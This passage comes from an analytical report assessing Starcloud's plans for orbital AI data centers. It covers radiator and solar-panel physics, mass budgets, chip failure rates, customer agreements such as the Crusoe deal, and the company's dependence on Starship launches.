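Starcloud-2 would be the first test in orbit of the cooling system that Starcloud wants to use from then on. According to The Next Web, it will have the largest folding radiator flown on a private satellite. It will also carry an Nvidia Blackwell GPU, one generation newer than the H100, along with an Amazon Web Services server blade and a bitcoin-mining computer. Johnston told GeekWire that the payload would also include several H100s.

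If the radiator unfolds and the chips run at eight kilowatts for weeks without overheating, Starcloud will have shown that it can cool a small group of GPUs continuously. Running the Amazon hardware would help show whether Starcloud can host computers that customers choose, which it eventually wants to do. Two of these satellites are booked for 2027, so if one develops a fault, Starcloud could compare it with the other to learn whether the cause is the design or a single bad part.

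Starcloud-3 would still need 25 times as much power. A radiator with the same shape and temperature would have to be five times as long and five times as wide. If its thickness stayed the same, it would vibrate at about a twenty-fifth of the frequency, so even gentle turns of the satellite could set it swaying for a long time. Starcloud could avoid this by joining many panels of the size it has already flown, but that would add hinges and pipe joints, any of which could fail. Either design would have 25 times the area, so debris would hit it about 25 times as often.

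The electrical system also changes. At 100 volts, eight kilowatts requires a current of 80 amps, but 200 kilowatts requires 2,000 amps, which would need very heavy cables. A higher voltage reduces the current, but high-voltage solar panels can spark in the thin, electrically charged gas around a satellite in low orbit. Starcloud-2 won't test the long shape and single reaction wheel planned for Starcloud-3 unless Starcloud gives it the same layout, and it can't test the release from Starship.

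Starcloud will also have little time to learn from Starcloud-2. If Starcloud-2 flies in mid-2027 and Starcloud-3 in late 2028, the company would have at most about 18 months of flight data, and it would have to settle much of the larger design well before the later launch. Delaying Starcloud-3 to 2029 or 2030 would help, because Starcloud could see how the coolant loops age before building dozens more.

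### Nvidia's computers for space

The H100s and Blackwell chip on Starcloud's small satellites are adapted from hardware for data centers on the ground. Nvidia is now working on a computer for orbit, the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia previews Vera Rubin Space-1 Module for orbital data centers* (2026) described it as based on a chip that combines two Rubin GPUs with one Vera processor. Johnston told SpaceNews that Starcloud is working on the module with Nvidia's ruggedization team, and that the design accounts for mass, heat and radiation.

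Nvidia (2026) announced the module on March 16, listing Starcloud among six companies using its products for space. It said the Rubin GPU would provide up to 25 times as much AI computing as the H100. Part of that gain comes from using less precise arithmetic. Nvidia's later figures imply about 50 petaflops per Rubin GPU, or 50 million billion operations a second, using four-bit numbers, while an H100 reaches about two petaflops with eight-bit numbers.

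The module isn't ready to fly. In March Nvidia said only that it would be available "at a later date". Mobility Engineering Technology's *NVIDIA’s Space 1 Vera Rubin Brings Data Center Computing to Orbit* reported that the company expected it later in the year. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said at the time that engineers still had to work out how to cool such systems in space. By August Starcloud and Nvidia were still developing the module, and Starcloud expected its satellites to be an early place to test it.

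On December 1, 2026, Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a much larger computer for orbit that it is designing with SpaceX. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) reported that the computer has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors, as many as Nvidia's equivalent rack on the ground. Nvidia is aiming for a third of that rack's mass and volume, not counting the solar panels or radiators. Like Starcloud's design, Kyber Galaxy uses a liquid loop and folding radiators.

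Nvidia wants Kyber Galaxy to serve as a model for other space companies, so Starcloud might be able to use parts of it. But the project could also erase Starcloud's lead in flight experience. A rack with 72 GPUs of the previous generation draws about 120 kilowatts, so a satellite carrying Kyber Galaxy would probably need well over 100 kilowatts at full load, much closer to Starcloud-3's power than to Starcloud-2's. If Nvidia meets its 2027 launch target, SpaceX could find out at least a year before Starcloud-3 flies whether a satellite of this size can stay cool.

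## Whether a three-ton, 200-kilowatt satellite adds up

At three tons and 200 kilowatts, Starcloud-3 has 15 kilograms for each kilowatt. The solar panels, radiator, coolant, computers, shielding, propulsion and structure all have to fit within that limit.

SpaceX's Starlink V3 is the closest comparison among mass-produced satellites. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) puts its mass at two tons and assumes it has 100 kilowatts of power. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) estimates about 60 kilowatts, and Forethought estimates about 50. The lower figures are more likely, because 100 kilowatts would require solar cells with 30% efficiency and Starlink uses cheaper silicon. At 50 to 60 kilowatts, V3 would produce 25 to 30 watts per kilogram, less than half of Starcloud-3's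 67. Starcloud-3 would not need Starlink's heavy antennas, but it would have to carry racks of computers and a cooling system.

### Solar panels

Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers 1,361 watts per square meter. At that intensity, generating 200 kilowatts takes about 490 square meters of panels if the cells are 30% efficient, which the best space cells are, or about 670 at 22%, a good figure for silicon. That is roughly two to two and a half tennis courts.

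Delivering 200 kilowatts to the chips for the satellite's whole life would take much more panel area. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), an analysis from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, assumes that pumps and other equipment add 25% to the chips' consumption, that power conversion loses 8%, and that the panels lose 15% of their output with age. With a small allowance for shade, each kilowatt at the chips requires 1.69 kilowatts of new panels. Starcloud-3 would therefore need about 1,130 square meters of panels, more than the area of four tennis courts. If Johnston's 200 kilowatts is the output of new panels, the chips would get only about 118 kilowatts by the end of the satellite's life.

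### The radiator

Nearly all of the 200 kilowatts ends up as heat. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the heat that a surface radiates:

P = εσAT⁴

Here P is the power in watts, A the area in square meters and T the temperature in kelvins. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and ε is the emissivity, the fraction of a perfect emitter's radiation that the surface gives off. With an emissivity of 0.9, a panel at 20°C (293 kelvins) radiates 377 watts per square meter from each face. A panel radiating from both faces would need an area of about 265 square meters to shed 200 kilowatts at that temperature, or about 160 square meters at 60°C.

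A real radiator also absorbs heat. If Earth fills a quarter of each face's view, the two faces together absorb about 105 watts of Earth's infrared per square meter of panel. If one face also points at the Sun, white paint that reflects 91% of sunlight absorbs another 122 watts per square meter. The table shows the panel area needed for 200 kilowatts in each case, ignoring the small amount of heat absorbed from sunlight that Earth reflects.

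| Radiator temperature | No absorbed heat | Edge-on to the Sun | One face in full sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 265 m² | 308 m² | 380 m² |
| 40°C | 204 m² | 228 m² | 265 m² |
| 60°C | 159 m² | 174 m² | 194 m² |

Starcloud-3 could probably keep its radiator edge-on to the Sun, which stays on one side of a dawn-dusk orbit, though the warm backs of the solar panels would add some heat. *AsterMind V1* (2026) cites a similar estimate of four square meters for four kilowatts at 45°C, with no absorbed heat. Forethought's calculation gives the same 633 watts per square meter at 20°C as Starcloud's white paper and undercounts Earth's infrared in the same way. But it also puts one face in full sun, so it comes close to the result here for an edge-on radiator. In every case the radiator is smaller than the solar panels, so area alone doesn't rule the design out.

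### Hot radiators and hot chips

The chips have to be hotter than the radiator, because the temperature drops a few degrees at each step as heat passes through the chip's package, the metal plate that coolant runs through, the coolant and the radiator panel. Forethought puts the practical ceiling for the coolant at 40 to 60°C. GPUs slow down at around 83 to 85°C, and the coolant typically runs 15 to 25 degrees below the chip. Elon Musk has suggested raising chip temperatures by 20% in kelvins, which would halve the size of the radiator. According to the World Economic Forum (2026), that would mean running the chips 50 to 70 degrees hotter, which today's chips couldn't survive.

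Even below that ceiling, chips are less efficient when they run hotter. Gaalema and colleagues started from the published operating point of Nvidia's Rubin GPU, with coolant at 45°C, and extrapolated to other temperatures. At 60°C, they expect the chip to use 29% more energy per token, the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step. A satellite with a fixed power supply would therefore produce 22% fewer tokens, though its radiator could be about 18% smaller. The radiator is probably only about a fifth of the satellite's mass, so shrinking it would not make up for the lost output. If the extrapolation is roughly right, Starcloud should keep its coolant near 45°C and accept the larger radiator.

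A chip can also overheat while the spacecraft as a whole is at a safe temperature, as the survey *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) warns. In simulations for *Space-CIM* (2026), GPUs with too little radiator developed hot spots at the processor and the memory beside it, and had to slow down.

Engineers disagree about whether the satellite needs pumps to cool its chips. Van Berkel thinks passive cooling, in which heat conducts from the chips to the radiator, "looks plausible" at 100 kilowatts. But that calculation uses a radiator at 97°C, a temperature taken from a post by Musk, and ignores absorbed heat and the losses between chip and panel. Taranis, a skeptical engineer, says in *datacenters in space are a terrible horrible no good idea* that powerful GPUs need liquid to carry their heat to a larger radiator elsewhere. Starcloud has chosen pumped liquid, which is safer at temperatures GPUs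 can tolerate, but the pumps, pipes and coolant take up part of the three tons.

### A mass budget

The budget below treats 200 kilowatts as the output of new panels, with 160 kilowatts reaching the computers.

| Item | Heavier estimate | Lighter estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 2,200 kg | 1,060 kg |
| Radiator and plumbing | 1,140 kg | 560 kg |
| Computers | 800 kg | 640 kg |
| Structure, propulsion, shielding and other parts | 1,120 kg | 360 kg |
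| **Total** | **5,260 kg** | **2,620 kg** |

The panel and radiator figures come from Forethought, which estimates 91 watts per kilogram for the Starlink V3 solar array and 189 for a stripped-down silicon array that nobody has flown. The radiators in its estimates are carbon-fiber panels that shed 175 watts of heat per kilogram at 20°C, or 360 with a lighter panel at 40°C.

The mass of the computers is based on *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), which assumes replaceable five-kilowatt units of 20 to 35 kilograms each, with 25 as the reference. Starcloud could make its computers lighter, since it doesn't need connectors that a robot can undo. The last row uses the middle and the bottom of the ranges that *Orbital Data Centers* gives for a 100-kilowatt satellite, so its figures may be too low for a 200-kilowatt one.

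Three tons is therefore possible, but only if nearly every item is at its lightest. The lighter budget leaves 380 kilograms, a margin of about 15%, which is within the 10 to 25% that Turyshev allows for growth during development. If Starcloud instead wants to deliver 200 kilowatts to the chips throughout the five years, even the lightest figures add up to about four tons.

The radiator needs the largest improvement over hardware already in orbit. Forethought puts the International Space Station's radiators at about 13 watts per kilogram, so a 200-kilowatt version would weigh over 15 tons. The lighter budget requires a radiator that sheds 28 times as much heat per kilogram. Johnston's claimed tenfold saving would not be enough, because the radiator would still weigh about 1.5 tons, half of the satellite's three, and would raise the lighter budget's total to 3.6 tons. However, his comparison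 may not count the same parts as Forethought's.

The solar panels need less improvement, but they are the heaviest item. Gaalema and colleagues list the station's newer roll-out arrays at 61.5 watts per kilogram, so 200 kilowatts of panels would weigh more than three tons on their own. They put the Starlink V3 array at 50 watts per kilogram, while Forethought puts it at 91. To match the lighter budget, Starcloud needs panels that produce two to four times as much power per kilogram as Starlink's.

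Neither total leaves room for large batteries. At an altitude of 600 kilometers, the longest eclipses in a dawn-dusk orbit last about 20 minutes. To run at full power through one, the satellite would need 460 to 920 kilograms of batteries, assuming the capacity Turyshev expects them to have late in life. Starcloud would probably have to pause most of the satellite's computing during these eclipses instead.

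### Where independent analyses disagree

Forethought concludes that cooling is unlikely to be a major bottleneck. In its scenarios, the radiator makes up only 8 to 13% of the satellite's mass. Turyshev doesn't dispute that a large enough radiator would work, but calculates that the whole satellite would weigh 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt, or 7 to 12 tons at 200 kilowatts. Even in an idealized case with no losses, the panels and radiator alone would weigh 23 kilograms per kilowatt, while Starcloud's figures allow only 15 for the whole satellite.

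Part of this gap comes from how power is measured. Turyshev counts only the power that still reaches the chips at the end of the satellite's life. By that measure, a three-ton Starcloud-3 whose panels produce 200 kilowatts when new has a mass of about 25 kilograms per kilowatt, rather than 15.

Much of the remaining gap comes from the radiator. Turyshev allows ten kilograms per square meter of two-sided panel, or five for each face, while Forethought allows 2.4 to 3.6 kilograms per square meter of two-sided panel, including the plumbing. The best evidence comes from NASA's ground tests of carbon-composite radiators, from which Forethought infers about 90 watts per kilogram for a complete system. Turyshev's radiator works out at about 100 watts per kilogram. Forethought's lighter design would need four times the performance inferred from the tests.

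Forethought is more optimistic about cooling, but its satellites are heavy too. In its slower scenario, 1,095 Starship flights would put about four gigawatts into orbit. That is less than four megawatts per flight, compared with the ten Johnston expects. Forethought assumes a reusable Starship carries 150 tons, so its satellites would weigh about 41 kilograms per kilowatt, well within Turyshev's range.

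Two studies propose much lighter designs. Bargatin and colleagues describe a two-kilowatt radiator that weighs only five kilograms. At the same weight per kilowatt, a radiator for Starcloud-3 would weigh 500 kilograms, but it would cover 600 square meters. Gaalema and colleagues propose a satellite with more than 100 kilowatts per ton, a target Musk has also given. It would have 16,000 panels of about three square meters, each with solar cells on the front, a computer behind them and a radiator on the back. The radiator would support the cells, so they would need no separate frame, and vapor inside it would spread the heat without pumps. The whole 16-megawatt satellite would weigh 150 tons. It would need very thin solar cells and custom versions of almost every part, including the chips.

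The design from Gaalema and colleagues suggests that 15 kilograms per kilowatt is physically possible. But Starcloud has described separate panels and radiators joined by a coolant loop, which is closer to what Turyshev and Forethought analyze. Based on their figures, a first version looks more likely to weigh four or five tons than three. If so, Starship would carry 30 to 37 satellites per flight instead of 50.

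### Compared with a gigawatt on the ground

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 200 kilowatts could power about 285 of them if nothing else on the satellite used electricity. *AsterMind V1* puts the power draw of a current Nvidia rack with 72 GPUs at 140 kilowatts. At that rate, Starcloud-3 could run about 100 of those GPUs, or just over 80 if only 160 kilowatts reaches the computers.

Matching a one-gigawatt campus would take 5,000 satellites at 200 kilowatts each, or 6,250 at 160 kilowatts. The 5,000 would weigh 15,000 tons and have over three square kilometers of solar panels. Launching them would take 100 flights at Johnston's figure of 50 satellites per flight. Because each satellite lasts about five years, Starcloud would have to replace 1,000 a year, which would take another 20 flights annually.

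The campus would still have a much better network. Van Berkel compared 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites by bisection bandwidth, the rate at which half the machines can send data to the other half. In a full ground network it equals ½NWB, where N is the number of racks or satellites, W the number of links from each rack and B the speed of a link. For 8,000 racks, that is the bandwidth of 4,000 × W links. Satellites in a flat grid, each linked to four neighbors, have only √N × B, or about 89 links' worth, and a cube-shaped formation has N^⅔ × B, or 400. Van Berkel concludes that inference in orbit may be feasible but that training the largest models there is unlikely to compete. The 5,000 satellites would be more like 5,000 small data centers, each best suited to models that fit in about one rack.

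Turyshev is also doubtful about interactive services, because they exchange a lot of data with users on the ground. This is less of a problem for text. In one of Turyshev's examples, a single laser link to the ground carries 148 gigabytes for every kilowatt-hour that a 100-kilowatt satellite uses, after allowing for clouds and time out of view. At 200 kilowatts, Starcloud-3 would get about 74 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour from the same link. Gaalema and colleagues estimate 0.2 joules per token, so a kilowatt-hour would produce about 18 million tokens, or roughly 70 megabytes of text. That is about a thousandth of the link's capacity, though video would use far more.

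### Five years without repair

Technicians can replace failed GPUs on the ground but not in orbit. Forethought assumes that 9% of chips fail each year, based on a Meta cluster of 16,384 H100s that had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. At that rate, Starcloud-3 would have about 62% of its GPUs still working after five years.

The 9% could be too low or too high. Counting all 419 failures would give 17% a year, so Forethought evidently left some out. But a failure that interrupts a job on the ground isn't always permanent, and Starcloud could restart some chips remotely. One reader of Forethought's analysis objected that it was generous to assume chips would fail no faster in space than on Earth. The reader added that hardware on the ground can keep earning money after five years if it isn't obsolete, while a satellite at the end of its life can't.

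To account for the failures, Forethought adds 38% to the cost of everything except the chips. That adjustment is probably too large for a business that sells computing by the hour. If 9% of the chips fail each year, about 80% would be working on average over the five years, so 25% more satellites would deliver the same total computing as if none had failed. Keeping full capacity until the end would take 60% more.

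A single fault can also disable several chips at once. Turyshev assumes that 12% of the five-kilowatt computing units fail each year, a planning figure rather than a measurement. At that rate, a satellite that started with 32 units would have about 18 still working after five years without replacements. Turyshev's design uses robots to replace the failed units, but Johnston told McKinsey that Starcloud's first few generations probably won't have robotic maintenance.

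The cooling loop needs spare pumps as well. Turyshev assumes 40 pumps per megawatt, each with a 4% chance of failing in a year. Starcloud-3 would have eight at that ratio, and the chance of all eight lasting five years is about one in five. A computing unit without coolant would heat up by about 0.4 degrees a second and use up a 25-degree safety margin in about a minute, so the satellite would have to cut the power without waiting for an operator on the ground.

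Debris looks like a smaller risk. Forethought reports no confirmed failures from debris in about 27,000 satellite-years of Starlink operation, but Starlink satellites don't have hundreds of square meters of coolant-filled panel. Turyshev's planning figures imply that a satellite the size of Starcloud-3 would have about a 10% chance of a radiator puncture over five years.

The solar panels would lose output about as fast as the chips fail. Forethought assumes that ordinary silicon cells lose 8% of their output each year, leaving 66% after five years. Cells made for long space missions lose only about 0.2% a year, but cost $50 to $100 per watt instead of $0.20 to $0.50. Since 62% of the chips would still be working by then, Starcloud could save weight by leaving out spare panels and letting the satellite's power fall to about 130 kilowatts. Johnston plans to fit extra panels instead. Compensating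 fully for the lost output would add about 550 kilograms to the lighter budget, bringing the total to almost 3.2 tons before any margin.

Starcloud will also lose whole satellites. Turyshev's target for 100-kilowatt satellites is to lose 1 to 3% a year, or 50 to 150 in a fleet of 5,000. According to Forethought, the systems that point a spacecraft cause roughly a fifth of all spacecraft failures, most often because reaction wheels wear out. Starcloud-3 would have only one wheel, which leaves fewer to wear out but no backup.

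Making the satellites last longer than five years might not help much, because they would still have their original chips. In an example from *Orbital Data Centers*, 10% of satellites fail each year while the best chips on the ground improve by 20% a year. Over five years, the satellites would deliver only about half as much computing as a fleet that never failed and always had the latest chips.

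## Customers, factory and rockets

Starcloud's firmest commitments are for Starcloud-2, which would have 4% of Starcloud-3's power. The company has signed customers for Starcloud-2 and booked launches for two of the satellites. For Starcloud-3, it has welded a chassis, ordered laser terminals and begun setting up a factory, but it has not announced a launch contract. Its only very large customer agreement is with Crusoe, a Denver company that builds data centers, and most public information about that agreement comes from Johnston.

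### Customers for the first satellites

| Organization | Arrangement | Who has described it |
|---|---|---|
| US defense bodies | Computing in orbit | Johnston |
| Capella Space | Analysis of its radar images on Starcloud-1 | Johnston |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | A server blade on Starcloud-2 | Press coverage |
| Google Cloud | A partnership with no published terms | Press coverage |
| Nvidia | Chips, investment and joint work on a module for space | Both companies |
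| Crusoe | A module on Starcloud-2 running Crusoe's cloud software | Both companies |
| Crusoe | 10 gigawatts for five years from 2032 | Johnston |

The best-known names on this list aren't yet large customers. The American Bazaar listed an AWS server blade among Starcloud-2's equipment, but the blade is a cheap experiment for AWS and doesn't commit it to buying computing from Starcloud. SpaceNews' *Starcloud orders Starlink lasers for orbital data center network* also names Google as a partner but gives no details. Nvidia is mainly a supplier and an investor.

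Starcloud's paying customers are mostly military organizations and operators of Earth-observation satellites. Johnston told SpaceNews that the company was working with "various Department of Defense entities". Starcloud hasn't named them or published the value of any contract.

In March, Johnston told SpaceNews that Starcloud-2 would be the company's first satellite to earn more than it cost to design, build and launch. In May he said the contracts Starcloud had already signed would pay for the satellite. The claim is plausible at the prices he describes. He told GeekWire in December that the $34 million Starcloud had raised by then would cover at least its next two launches, so Starcloud-2 probably costs well under $34 million. Its eight kilowatts could run about ten H100s. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour on the ground and Starcloud charges 100 times as much, ten of them would earn $17.5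 million in a year of continuous use, compared with $175,000 at the ground price.

Starcloud therefore needs customers who will pay the higher price, but it wouldn't need to sell every hour. The satellite also has to work, since customers usually pay for a service in orbit only once it is running. Johnston was talking about a single satellite when he mentioned the contracts, so it is unclear whether they cover the second Starcloud-2.

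### The 10-gigawatt agreement with Crusoe

In October 2025, Crusoe (2025) committed only to putting a module running its cloud software on the Starcloud satellite then due in late 2026, and to offering limited GPU capacity from it by early 2027. Starcloud would supply the satellite and Crusoe would deal with the users, a split that Sacra, a private-company research firm, also describes. The delay to Starcloud-2 has put Crusoe's early 2027 date in doubt.

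Johnston described a far larger deal to GeekWire two months later. Crusoe would take 10 gigawatts for five years from 2032, at three cents per kilowatt-hour, for a total of $13.1 billion. The total is correct if Crusoe uses all 10 gigawatts continuously. Johnston called this a contract, and in May he told SpaceNews that the two companies had signed it.

Crusoe's announcement contains none of those terms, only a statement that the companies have "aligned to power larger data centers in space" as the amount of computing there grows. Neither company has published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether it legally binds either of them. It probably doesn't commit them to much. Starcloud had raised $34 million, so it would have been reckless to promise 10 gigawatts and agree to pay damages if it failed to deliver. Crusoe would have nothing to pay for until the satellites were working. The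 most likely arrangement is that Crusoe will buy the power at a set price if Starcloud can supply it.

Ten gigawatts is also about twice the 4.9 gigawatts that Crusoe had under contract on the ground in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crusoe Touts 5 Gigawatts of Data Centers, Pauses Wyoming Site* (2026). Crusoe had just stopped work on a 1.8-gigawatt campus in Wyoming at its customer's request. Since a customer can halt a project on the ground that already has a site and a developer, an agreement for satellites that don't exist yet is weak evidence of future sales.

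Starcloud would struggle to deliver the power even if Crusoe wanted all of it. Ten gigawatts would take 50,000 satellites and, at 50 per flight, 1,000 Starship launches. If Starcloud met its target of launching 100 satellites a week and each lasted five years, the fleet would level off at 26,000 satellites, or 5.2 gigawatts. To supply 10 gigawatts to Crusoe alone, Starcloud would have to launch almost twice as fast.

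### Selling GPU time or renting out a powered box

A Starcloud-3 could earn money by selling GPU time on Starcloud's own chips or by renting Johnston's "box" to customers who bring their own chips. Johnston calls the box model "infrastructure and energy as a service", according to SpaceNews' *Starcloud seeks more orbital data center funding shortly after unicorn status*.

Starcloud would bring in far more revenue by renting out GPUs than by selling power. If Starcloud-3 carried 100 GPUs and each rented for $3 an hour around the clock, the satellite would bring in $2.6 million a year. Starcloud would first have to buy the chips, probably for several million dollars, and would lose money whenever they failed or had no work. If it sold only power, 200 kilowatts at Crusoe's price would bring in about $53,000 a year.

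That is too little to support the plan. Over five years, the satellite would earn about $263,000 from power. Launching its three tons would cost $1.5 million at $500 per kilogram, the price Johnston says he needs. At about $88 per kilogram, power sales would cover the launch but leave nothing to pay for the satellite.

Three cents may therefore be the price of the electricity alone. Data-center landlords in the United States usually charge for the building and its cooling separately from electricity. Their rents have averaged roughly $150 to $200 a month per kilowatt in recent years. At those rents, a Starcloud-3 would bring in another $1.8 million to $2.4 million over five years, enough to cover the launch and leave some money for the satellite. But Johnston gave GeekWire only an energy price, and the $13.1 billion total includes no rent.

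Under the box model, customers also take a risk they don't face on the ground. Tenants can wait for a repair or move their servers to another building if a landlord's cooling system breaks down, but customers can't get their chips back if a satellite's radiator leaks. Starcloud might have to insure the chips or refund customers when a satellite fails, and would then take back some of the financial risk the model is supposed to remove.

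### The Woodinville factory

Starcloud is developing production lines for Starcloud-3 in Woodinville, near its Redmond headquarters. Johnston told SpaceNews that the company had to build the satellites itself "because the cost equation is brutal". In March, SpaceNews reported the factory's size as 3,000 square meters. The August funding release, as published by StorageNewsletter, lists it as 100,000 square feet, or about 9,300 square meters. Starcloud may have taken more space after March, or the earlier figure may cover only part of the building.

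Starcloud had 12 employees in December 2025, so a factory of either size is a big step. It has not announced a finished Starcloud-3, when the production lines will start work, or how many satellites they could make. The welded chassis shows that it has started building hardware, but the panels, radiator and cooling loop are much harder to make than the chassis.

The Woodinville factory looks suited to early production but not to the full constellation. With silicon cells, each Starcloud-3 needs about 670 square meters of solar panels, so the unfolded panels of 14 satellites would cover the factory floor. Building 100 satellites a week would take 67,000 square meters of panels, about seven times the floor area. Starcloud could buy the panels from a supplier and test them folded or in sections. To keep 88,000 satellites in orbit, each lasting five years, it would have to build about 48 a day.

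In May 2026, Starcloud signed an order for more than 50 Starlink Mini Lasers from SpaceX, which gives a better idea of its first production run. At two per satellite, that is enough for at least 25 satellites. Johnston told SpaceNews that he expected most of them to be Starcloud-3s. If two are Starcloud-2s and 23 are Starcloud-3s, they would provide about 4.6 megawatts, slightly less than half of what he expects from one Starship flight. Neither company gave a price for the order.

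Each terminal can carry up to 25 gigabits a second over up to 4,000 kilometers. That is more than enough for text. A terabyte of model data would take over five minutes to upload to each satellite, which is acceptable for occasional updates. The order makes Starcloud depend on SpaceX for its data connection as well as its launches, though Johnston has named Amazon's and Kepler's networks as alternatives.

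### Starship's flights so far

SpaceX flew Starship on 11 test flights between April 2023 and October 2025, none of which went into orbit. After another suborbital test in July 2026, it reached orbit for the first time on September 28. Hill reported that Starship released 26 Starlink V3 satellites before SpaceX cut the planned 10-hour mission short after an engine problem. SpaceX caught a Starship returning from orbit on November 14.

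These flights showed that Starship can release satellites through the kind of dispenser Starcloud-3 needs, and that its upper stage can survive the return from orbit. SpaceX hasn't yet shown that it can fly the same upper stage again quickly and cheaply. If it had to spend months refurbishing each one, it would need many more of them to reach the flight rates in Starcloud's plan.

The first load of satellites, 26, was also well below the intended one. SpaceX said in the prospectus for its stock market listing that a Starship would be able to carry 60 V3 satellites, according to The Space Review. At van Berkel's estimate of two tons each, the 26 weighed about 52 tons and 60 would weigh 120. If 120 tons is the practical limit, a Starship could carry 40 Starcloud-3s instead of Johnston's 50, for a total of eight megawatts.

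Starcloud would also need an orbit that is harder to reach. A rocket launching eastward gets a boost from Earth's rotation, but one heading for a dawn-dusk orbit flies nearly north or south and doesn't get that boost. Starship will therefore carry less to Starcloud's orbit than to an ordinary Starlink orbit. SpaceX would need flight paths from Texas or Florida that keep the rocket away from cities. Its own data-center satellites would benefit from the same constant sunlight, so it has a reason to solve this problem too.

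### The wait for outside customers

Johnston's estimate of 18 to 24 months, counted from September 28, 2026, would put the first outside payloads between March and September 2028. In his Sequoia Capital interview in early 2026, he had estimated 12 to 18 months.

He gave his later estimate of "2029 or 2030" in the spring, before Starship had reached orbit, so the September flight is a reason to take 2028 more seriously. But the 18 to 24 months is still a guess about what SpaceX will choose to do, and SpaceX has to make a lot of progress first.

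SpaceX has to launch V3 satellites regularly and reuse both stages of the rocket. It also has a long queue of its own payloads. Replacing the roughly 10,000 satellites now in the Starlink network with V3s would take 167 flights at 60 satellites per flight. The prospectus says that Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy can't launch V3s or the new satellites that will connect directly to phones, so SpaceX can't use its older rockets to shorten the queue. NASA is also relying on a version of Starship to land astronauts on the Moon, and refueling it in orbit will take many flights.

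SpaceX then has to sell the remaining capacity. One of its sales managers hinted at shared Starship flights in August 2025, but the company had not announced a program by May 2026, according to SpaceNews' *Exolaunch and SEOPS purchase Falcon 9 launches for dedicated rideshare missions*. Other customers may also fly first. Starlab, a planned commercial space station, has had a Starship launch booked since 2024.

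Starcloud would meanwhile have to fly Starcloud-2, fix any problems with its radiator, and show SpaceX that a Starcloud-3 can leave the dispenser without damaging the rocket or the other satellites. Launching a single test satellite on someone else's flight in late 2028 seems possible. Launching a full load of 50 before 2029 would require almost everything to go right at both companies.

### The launches Starcloud has booked

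Starcloud's only known launch bookings are two for Starcloud-2 in 2027, which together would put 16 kilowatts in orbit. In May, Starcloud expected the first launch in January 2027, but by August it was giving only the year. Dina reported that the August funding would help pay for later launch capacity that Starcloud had not yet secured.

Starcloud will find it hard to book more shared flights. SpaceX had sold every place on the flights it listed through the end of 2027, and by August it had paused new bookings. Brokers have begun buying whole launches and reselling the space. Exolaunch bought two Falcon 9 launches, planned for no earlier than late 2027 and 2028, and SEOPS bought one, according to Via Satellite's *Rideshare Providers SEOPS and Exolaunch Buy Dedicated Falcon 9 Missions* (2026). Starcloud could buy places from these brokers for more Starcloud-2s, or buy a whole Falcon 9 launch,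 as Portal Space Systems did for a 2028 mission, according to Payload.

Either option would let Starcloud keep serving defense and Earth-observation customers, but neither would bring it close to competing with data centers on the ground. It would take 25 Starcloud-2s to match one Starcloud-3, and together they would weigh over 11 tons, nearly four times as much. Falcon 9 probably can't carry Starcloud-3. The rocket can lift several times the weight of a V3 satellite, so if it can't launch one, the likely obstacle is size. Starcloud-3 is meant for the same dispenser and would have the same problem.

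### SpaceX as supplier and rival

SpaceX is developing a satellite much like Starcloud-3. In March 2026, Elon Musk outlined an "AI Sat Mini" with 100 kilowatts for its processors. By August the company was working on the AI1, which Deutscher described as having a 230-foot (70-meter) wingspan and about the same computing capacity as Starcloud-3. At that wingspan, silicon panels about ten meters deep would be enough for 200 kilowatts. SpaceX plans to start mass production as soon as the end of 2027 for the project, which GeekWire calls Starmind. It aims to begin launching its data-center satellites as soon as 2028, when it may have approval as well as its own rockets and factories.

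Johnston doesn't think this will shut Starcloud out. He expects SpaceX to use its satellites mainly for Tesla, the carmaker, and xAI, the Musk company SpaceX acquired in February 2026. He thinks SpaceX is less likely to rent out infrastructure that customers can use to sell computing to their own users. He also says SpaceX wants customers for Starship and its communications network.

SpaceX's record partly supports him. It has launched satellites on Falcon 9 for OneWeb and Amazon, which both compete with Starlink. But SpaceX could launch their satellites while still flying Falcon 9 very often for itself, and Starship flights will be scarcer at first. SpaceX couldn't use a flight carrying 50 Starcloud-3s for its own satellites, so it would have reason to charge Starcloud a high price or make it wait. If SpaceX had more computing capacity than xAI and Tesla needed, it could also rent out the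 rest and compete with Starcloud for customers.

### Google and Cowboy Space

Google has reduced its dependence on SpaceX by ordering a launch from Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin. Jewett (2026) reported on November 19, in *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*, that Google had signed a deal to launch satellites for its orbital computing project on New Glenn, a large, partly reusable rocket. Google had flown its first prototype on a SpaceX rocket seven weeks earlier.

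Starcloud could do the same. Blue Origin advertises that New Glenn can carry 45 tons to low orbit, enough by weight for 15 Starcloud-3s, or three megawatts. Fewer might fit, and Starcloud would have to redesign how they stack and deploy. New Glenn throws away its upper stage on every flight, so it is unlikely to reach the low prices that Starcloud's larger plan requires. It could still launch an early batch if Starship were late, so customers could see whether the satellites work.

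Cowboy Space has chosen to build its own rocket, and it raised $275 million in May 2026. The rocket's upper stage is designed to become a data center once it reaches orbit, according to SpaceNews' *Cowboy raises $275 million to build rockets*. This saves the weight of a separate satellite frame, and the company doesn't have to bring the stage back to Earth. But every flight uses up a set of engines and tanks, which SpaceX hopes to avoid with Starship.

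Cowboy expects to fire its first engine in 2027, and in July 2026 it reached a deal to test its propulsion system at a NASA site in Mississippi, GeekWire reported. Howell reports in *Cowboy Space raises $275 million to launch AI data centers* that the company plans its first launch for 2028. That would be extremely fast. Blue Origin, with far more money and staff, announced New Glenn in 2016 and first flew it in 2025. Starcloud has avoided the cost of developing a rocket and can spend the $450 million it has raised on satellites and launches, but it can't make Starship available any sooner.

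## When orbit would be cheaper than the ground

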